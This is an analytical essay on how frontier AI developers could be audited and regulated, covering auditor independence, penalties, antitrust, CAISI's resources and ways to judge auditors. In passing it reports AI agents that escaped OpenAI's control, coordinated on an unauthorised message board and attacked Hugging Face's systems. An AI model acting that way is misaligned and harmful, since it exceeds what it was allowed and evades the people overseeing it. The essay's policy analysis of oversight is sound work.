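If all clients pay equal fees, an auditor with 200 clients loses 0.5% of its revenue when one leaves, while an auditor with five loses 20%. The percentage is higher still if several auditors divide those five clients. Suppose three auditors share five developers, each developer uses one auditor, and every auditor has at least one client. At least two of the auditors will then have only one or two clients, and losing one would cost each of them at least half its revenue.

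Independence rules cannot remove this dependence. The income cap that Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) proposed would not help an auditor whose only clients are the five developers, because at least one of them must provide 20% or more of its income. To meet a 10% cap, the auditor would have to earn at least half its income elsewhere.

An auditor could depend less on any one frontier developer by also auditing smaller AI companies. If it charges five frontier developers $1 million each and 100 smaller companies $100,000 each, one frontier developer accounts for about 7% of its revenue. However, the smaller companies may have hired the auditor because it works for frontier developers, so if one of those developers left, some smaller companies might leave too.

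Developers also have few auditors to choose from. If there are three and a developer dismisses one, only two are left, and in such a small industry people will notice and ask why. A government could require both sides to explain the split publicly, much as listed American companies have to report a change of financial auditor. A more direct solution would be for a public body to assign the auditors, so that a developer could not drop one for being strict.

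Personal connections between evaluators and AI developers have already caused a dispute. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed placing outside evaluators such as METR inside AI companies. David Sacks, formerly President Trump's chief AI adviser, replied that METR was not independent because it was intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff, according to a Townhall opinion column, *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026). Such ties would not prove that METR's findings are biased, but they would be a good reason for someone else to recheck them. A rule that excluded everyone with a connection to a developer, however, might leave hardly anyone able to do the evaluations.

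### Punishing a company that others rely on

If a regulator withdraws a certificate from one of 200 similar companies, customers can easily go elsewhere. Withdrawing one from one of five frontier developers could disrupt hospitals, banks and government agencies that have built their systems on that developer's models. Officials may decide that the punishment would do more harm than the violation, and a developer that expects this has less reason to fear a bad audit.

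The US government has nevertheless acted against a frontier developer. Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year* reports that the Pentagon effectively blacklisted Anthropic in February 2026, and that in June the Commerce Department ordered the company to cut off foreign access to its two most advanced models. But the Pentagon was punishing Anthropic for refusing to loosen its safeguards on autonomous weapons and surveillance.

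The June order had little to do with safety testing either. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's small office for evaluating frontier models, had apparently tested one of the models days earlier. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reported that these tests had little influence and that the decision came from a struggle between people close to the president. A company cannot avoid this kind of punishment by passing its audits, so the threat gives it little extra reason to comply.

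Smaller penalties are more credible. For example, a regulator could hold back one new model until the developer fixed a fault. Customers do not yet depend on an unreleased model, but the developer loses sales every week it is delayed. Such a delay is feasible, since OpenAI itself halted the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September after the model performed poorly in safety tests (Walker, 2026, *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs*).

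Delaying a release does not reduce the danger from models that a company uses only internally. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July were mostly running an internal research model. To deal with that danger, a regulator would need the power to stop a test or restrict a model's use inside the company.

### When the regulated companies supply the expertise

The companies that would have to meet a safety standard hold much of the knowledge needed to write it. OpenAI's June 2026 proposal would have CAISI develop its evaluation methods with developers and rely partly on measurements that developers supply. Khan accepts that some industry input is unavoidable, but warns that whoever defines the benchmark for a danger also defines what counts as dangerous. Congress could pass an apparently neutral law and still end up enforcing the industry's preferences.

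Khan proposes publishing the methods, having outsiders validate them and leaving the final wording to the public body. CAISI would also have to hire people from frontier developers, because few others have the expertise. Khan therefore recommends conflict-of-interest rules and waiting periods for people who move between CAISI and the developers.

Disagreement between developers can help officials question each company's advice. Eight days after OpenAI published its plan, Anthropic proposed a system in which the government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed its tests. OpenAI's plan would let CAISI only recommend changes. Officials lose this check when all five companies want the same thing, such as a test they already pass.

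### Ferguson's warning about a "moat"

Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), suspects that leading AI companies want regulation because it would keep out competitors. *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (Godoy, 2026) quotes him as saying that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that seek new regulations and an antitrust exemption at the same time. Two weeks later, Walker reported his claim that AI companies were trying to frighten Americans into supporting a regulatory "moat" that would stop smaller rivals from catching up.

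Some of those rivals agree, including Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of the Canadian AI company Cohere. He objected to letting a small group of companies with shared commercial interests write the rules under an antitrust waiver, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. According to Townhall's column, the Civil Aeronautics Board, which once regulated American airlines, approved no new major carriers in 40 years.

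The column also argues that audits favour large companies because their cost is fixed. This is true, but the fee itself is a fairly small barrier if the law exempts small companies. For a developer at ARI's threshold of $100 million in annual training costs, a $1 million audit would add 1% to those costs, and a deeper $5 million audit would add 5%.

Other barriers could matter more. Khan compares the audit and testing requirements to a "tollbooth" that a start-up reaches as it becomes a frontier developer, and says the effect depends on where the law sets the threshold and who pays. A newcomer might also have to wait for an audit if the few qualified auditors had long contracts with its established rivals. A government could prevent this by reserving some of the auditors' time for new entrants.

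The content of a standard can also favour certain business models. If every developer must be able to monitor how people use its models, companies that sell access through their own servers can comply, but companies that release model weights for anyone to download cannot, because they no longer see what users do. The rule might still be justified if the model could help someone build a weapon. Officials should ask for evidence that the rule reduces a specific danger and hear from open-weight developers before adopting it.

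In August 2026, Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream* reported that Ferguson, the FTC chairman, thought competition between developers of language models already looked healthy. Ferguson was more worried about the supply of chips, energy and construction. This view weakens the claim that a few companies are about to shut everyone else out. New rules could reduce competition, but there was no sign that the established developers had already stopped competing.

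A company's motives for supporting a rule also do not settle whether the rule is good. A developer may support compulsory audits because they would burden its rivals, but the audits could still prevent an accident. The moat argument is most useful for checking how easily a new company can get an audit and whether it can meet the standard by a different method than its rivals use.

### Safety agreements and antitrust law

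Amodei's September essay called on developers to slow down together, and said the government would need to grant a "narrow waiver" from antitrust law for certain conversations about safety. The heads of OpenAI and SpaceX supported the idea of slowing down. Four consumers soon sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google under the Sherman Act, the main US law against agreements that restrain trade. Stan (2026) reported in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that the complaint relies on the companies' own public statements.

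Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* explains that a court could treat a joint slowdown as an agreement between competitors to restrict output or innovation. Existing legal protections, such as those for joint research, only partly cover these agreements.

Sharing technical warnings carries much less antitrust risk than discussing release dates, investment or the pace of development, which companies normally have to decide separately. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* cites a 2014 statement in which the Justice Department and the FTC said that properly designed exchanges of information about cyber threats were unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. Developers could probably exchange details of an attack or a weakness in a model on the same basis. Technical standards can also raise problems if they affect how companies design their products or exclude some of them from the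 market.

Supporters of an antitrust exemption argue that fear of lawsuits discourages useful cooperation. But OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, said the company had already been working on safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks and did not need a waiver to talk to them. Most of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also opposed an exemption, although many wanted official guidance. One noted that industries have long used safety to justify standards that restrict competition.

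Another of the Chamber's experts doubted that courts could weigh safety benefits against a loss of competition at all, and cited a 1978 Supreme Court case. The National Society of Professional Engineers had banned its members from competing on price, arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe work, and the Court rejected this defence. Courts might also reject it from AI companies that agreed to delay their models for safety.

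Guidance would help companies distinguish sharing a warning from agreeing on a timetable. The government withdrew its general guidelines on cooperation between competitors in December 2024, and the Justice Department and FTC asked for comments by April 2026 on replacing them (*Justice Department and Federal Trade Commission Seek Public Comment for Guidance*). The Justice Department can also review a specific plan and say whether it intends to challenge it. Neither kind of advice prevents private lawsuits, though courts may find it persuasive.

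It would be better for a public body to set the requirements of a demanding safety standard itself. The five developers, smaller companies and outside experts could all advise it, and the developers would not have to reach an agreement with one another. A legal requirement to delay a dangerous model would also bind a developer that refused to join a voluntary pact.

### Why disasters reveal little about auditors

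Fathom (2026), which supports the FRONTIER Act, describes the auditors that the bill would license as "accountable for real-world outcomes". But catastrophes are too rare to provide much evidence about an auditor's work, as the earlier example of a careful and a careless auditor showed, and regulating only a handful of companies leaves even less evidence.

Suppose that each developer has a 2% chance of a disaster each year under careful auditing and a 4% chance under poor auditing, and that the risks are independent. With five developers, the chance of five years without a disaster is 0.98^25, or about 60%, under careful auditing and 0.96^25, or about 36%, under poor auditing. The table shows how the chance of a clean record changes with the number of companies and years.

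| Companies and period | No disaster with careful auditing | No disaster with poor auditing |
|---|---|---|
| One developer, five years | 90% | 82% |
| Five developers, five years | 60% | 36% |
| Five developers, 15 years | 22% | 5% |
| 200 companies, one year | 2% | Less than 0.1% |

Suppose officials initially think careful and poor auditing are equally likely. After five years without a disaster among the five developers, they should be only 63% confident that the auditing is careful. If at least one disaster happens in that time, they should be only 62% confident that the auditing is poor.

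If 200 companies faced the same risks, officials could expect about four disasters a year under careful auditing and eight under poor auditing, a difference they could detect within a few years. Frontier AI auditors are harder to judge than even the five-developer example suggests, because each may work for only one or two of the companies. Developers also share methods and may share hidden flaws, so five clean records are weaker evidence than they would be if the developers' risks were independent. Their models change so quickly that officials may learn little about an auditor's competence in 2030 from its success in 2027.

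Near misses could provide much more evidence. Suppose they are 100 times as common as disasters and double when the risk of disaster doubles. The five developers would have about ten a year under careful auditing and 20 under poor auditing. If officials treated 15 or more as a sign of poor auditing, they would be right about nine times in ten after one year, provided the incidents were independent and the companies reported all of them.

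Officials would first have to decide what counts as a near miss. According to Holland & Knight, OpenAI's July escape involved about 1,200 agents and more than 70,000 messages on an unauthorised message board, and hundreds of the agents attacked Hugging Face's systems. Officials could record this as one near miss or as hundreds. By late September, Walker reported, OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of potential security incidents. A raw total of these would mix serious failures with false alarms.

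Defining an incident can take years. Khan notes that in 2022 Congress passed a law on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure, and four years later there was still no settled definition of a reportable incident. Incident counts can also mislead, because a careful company or auditor finds more problems than a careless one. Officials should therefore punish concealment rather than high counts, and check whether the auditor missed a fault it should have found.

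A government could also test auditors directly by having an independent team hide known faults in a copy of a developer's system. If the team hid 20 faults, an auditor that normally finds 90% of them would have about a 96% chance of finding at least 16, while one that normally finds 60% would have about a 5% chance. This would work best for familiar weaknesses, such as insecure servers or faulty monitors, because the team can't plant dangers that experts haven't thought of.

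Fathom's claim is therefore plausible for frequent failures that officials can count or reproduce. For catastrophic risks, the government would have to judge auditors mainly by the quality of their tests and by repeated checks of their work. Waiting for real-world results would take too long, and revoking a licence after a catastrophe would be a poor remedy.

### Companies that share the cost of one failure

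A small industry is easier to watch. Officials could meet representatives of every White House Accord signatory in one day, as CNA reported in *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, and a customer can easily compare six companies' commitments. None of the six can go unnoticed among hundreds of members, as a chemical company could in Responsible Care.

Each company also has more reason to care about its rivals' safety, because an accident at one could drive customers away from the others or bring stricter laws. The US nuclear industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations in 1979, after the accident at Three Mile Island damaged public confidence in nuclear power. Its inspection teams include experts from the plant operators, who know enough to notice problems an outsider might miss.

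US nuclear operators also share the cost of an accident. If the damage at one plant exceeds that plant's own insurance, federal law requires the other operators to contribute. A similar law for AI could give developers a direct financial interest in one another's safety. For example, if an accident at one developer could require each of the other four to pay up to $1 billion, they would want to know how that developer protects its model weights. The careless developer would still have to bear a large part of the cost, because otherwise it would have less reason to prevent the accident.

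Competition makes the nuclear arrangement hard to copy. American nuclear operators have traditionally sold electricity in different areas, often at regulated prices, so one company's secrets were of limited use to another. AI developers compete for the same customers and researchers. An OpenAI employee inspecting Anthropic could learn a great deal that had nothing to do with safety, and regular meetings between competitors would raise the antitrust questions again. A developer might also hope to win customers from a rival that had an accident.

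An outside body could inspect all five developers and share only its safety findings. It would still need official support, because companies could leave the scheme or refuse to fix a fault, and frontier AI has no regulator like the one that backs the nuclear institute.

### Should the government do the examinations itself?

Khan argues that a government regulating only five developers may not need private auditors. FedRAMP, the US programme for approving cloud services used by federal agencies, relies on private assessors because there are too many services for officials to examine directly. Khan argues that this reason hardly applies to frontier AI, and that Congress should seriously consider having the government audit the developers itself.

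Government examiners would not depend on a developer for their next contract. They could also use classified information about weapons and cyberattacks, which a private auditor may not be allowed to see. Khan thinks this system could be quicker to set up than a new market of certified auditors. The government would still need more experts, better testing methods and access to the models. Its agencies also do not yet have good arrangements for sharing classified information with CAISI. Khan accepts that a mix of public and private examiners may be reasonable if the number of models grows.

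Brundage and colleagues prefer private auditors, partly because governments struggle to hire enough specialists, and CAISI's budget supports that argument. The office received $10 million in fiscal year 2026, the same as in each of the previous two years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Five company audits at $1 million each would use half of that. Five deeper audits at $5 million each would cost $25 million, before CAISI paid for any other work.

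CAISI could get more money. A bill to make it permanent would give it $20 million a year, and the bill's sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, thinks it will eventually need about $100 million. That would be enough for five deep audits a year and a substantial research programme. Khan warns, however, that the main difficulties would be competing with AI companies' salaries and building secure computing facilities, both of which may take longer than passing a budget.

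The United Kingdom has shown that a government can build this kind of expertise. The UK AI Security Institute has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff, according to Transformer. OpenAI's published report on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on Mythos and Fable both list several vulnerabilities that the British institute found, but none that CAISI found. The comparison is imperfect because CAISI may have found vulnerabilities that the companies did not publish. But it suggests that a well-funded public body can help make models built in another country safer.

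CAISI's political difficulties are harder to fix with money. In April 2026 the White House removed its director, Collin Burns, after four days. Transformer attributes the decision partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic, Burns's former employer. The next director, Chris Fall, resigned after about three months. In June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its model assessments.

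The office has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. By November it still had no permanent director, and officials had asked its staff to report informally to a White House office, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). Some people thought this might bring the center more influence and funding, but critics feared the White House could change or suppress findings that embarrassed the industry.

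Khan is right that five companies are few enough for a government to examine, but CAISI is not yet ready to do it alone. Independence from the developers is also not enough if politicians can remove CAISI's director or hide its results. Congress could give the director a fixed term and require CAISI to publish at least a summary of each examination. Until then, private auditors provide some protection against political interference, and government examiners provide some protection against auditors who want to please their clients.

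A government examination also needs consequences. OpenAI's plan would make testing compulsory for the most capable models but would not let CAISI block their release. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could go ahead without the test. If developers submitted 20 models in a year and CAISI had time to examine only ten, the other ten could reach the public unexamined. Khan suggests a limited extension instead, which would give officials more time without letting them delay a model indefinitely.

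The British institute cannot block models either, although Transformer reports that the institute has more influence within its own government than CAISI does. Its record is good evidence that public experts can find serious faults, but weaker evidence that they can make an unwilling developer fix them.

### How many auditors and schemes the market can support

The number of auditors depends heavily on how much work the law requires. Suppose an auditor needs $5 million a year to employ enough specialists in biology, computer security and AI. If each of five developers pays $1 million a year for an audit, the market can support only one auditor. If each pays $5 million, it can support five, but each auditor will have only one client on average.

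A single auditor would be as hard to suspend as a single scheme, and its mistakes would affect every developer. With five auditors for five developers, developers would have more choice, but each auditor would depend almost entirely on one client. Two or three auditors would be a reasonable compromise if a public body assigned the work. If two of them examined each developer, the auditors would have ten audits to share instead of five, and officials could compare the results. This would also double the demand for scarce experts, so a government might begin by duplicating only the most important tests.

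The number of licences may be a poor measure of competition. Connecticut allows up to five independent verification organisations, which would be plenty for frontier developers alone. The market can support more if they also audit hospitals, banks and smaller AI companies. Officials should still check how many can examine a frontier model, since ten licensed auditors may include only two that can.

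Having several schemes with different safety standards makes less sense when only a handful of companies are regulated. If two developers followed one scheme and three followed another, officials would struggle to tell whether a difference in safety came from the schemes or from the companies. They could learn more by having auditors try different tests on the same model. California's November proposals resemble this approach, with one public baseline and several licensed auditors that design their own tests.
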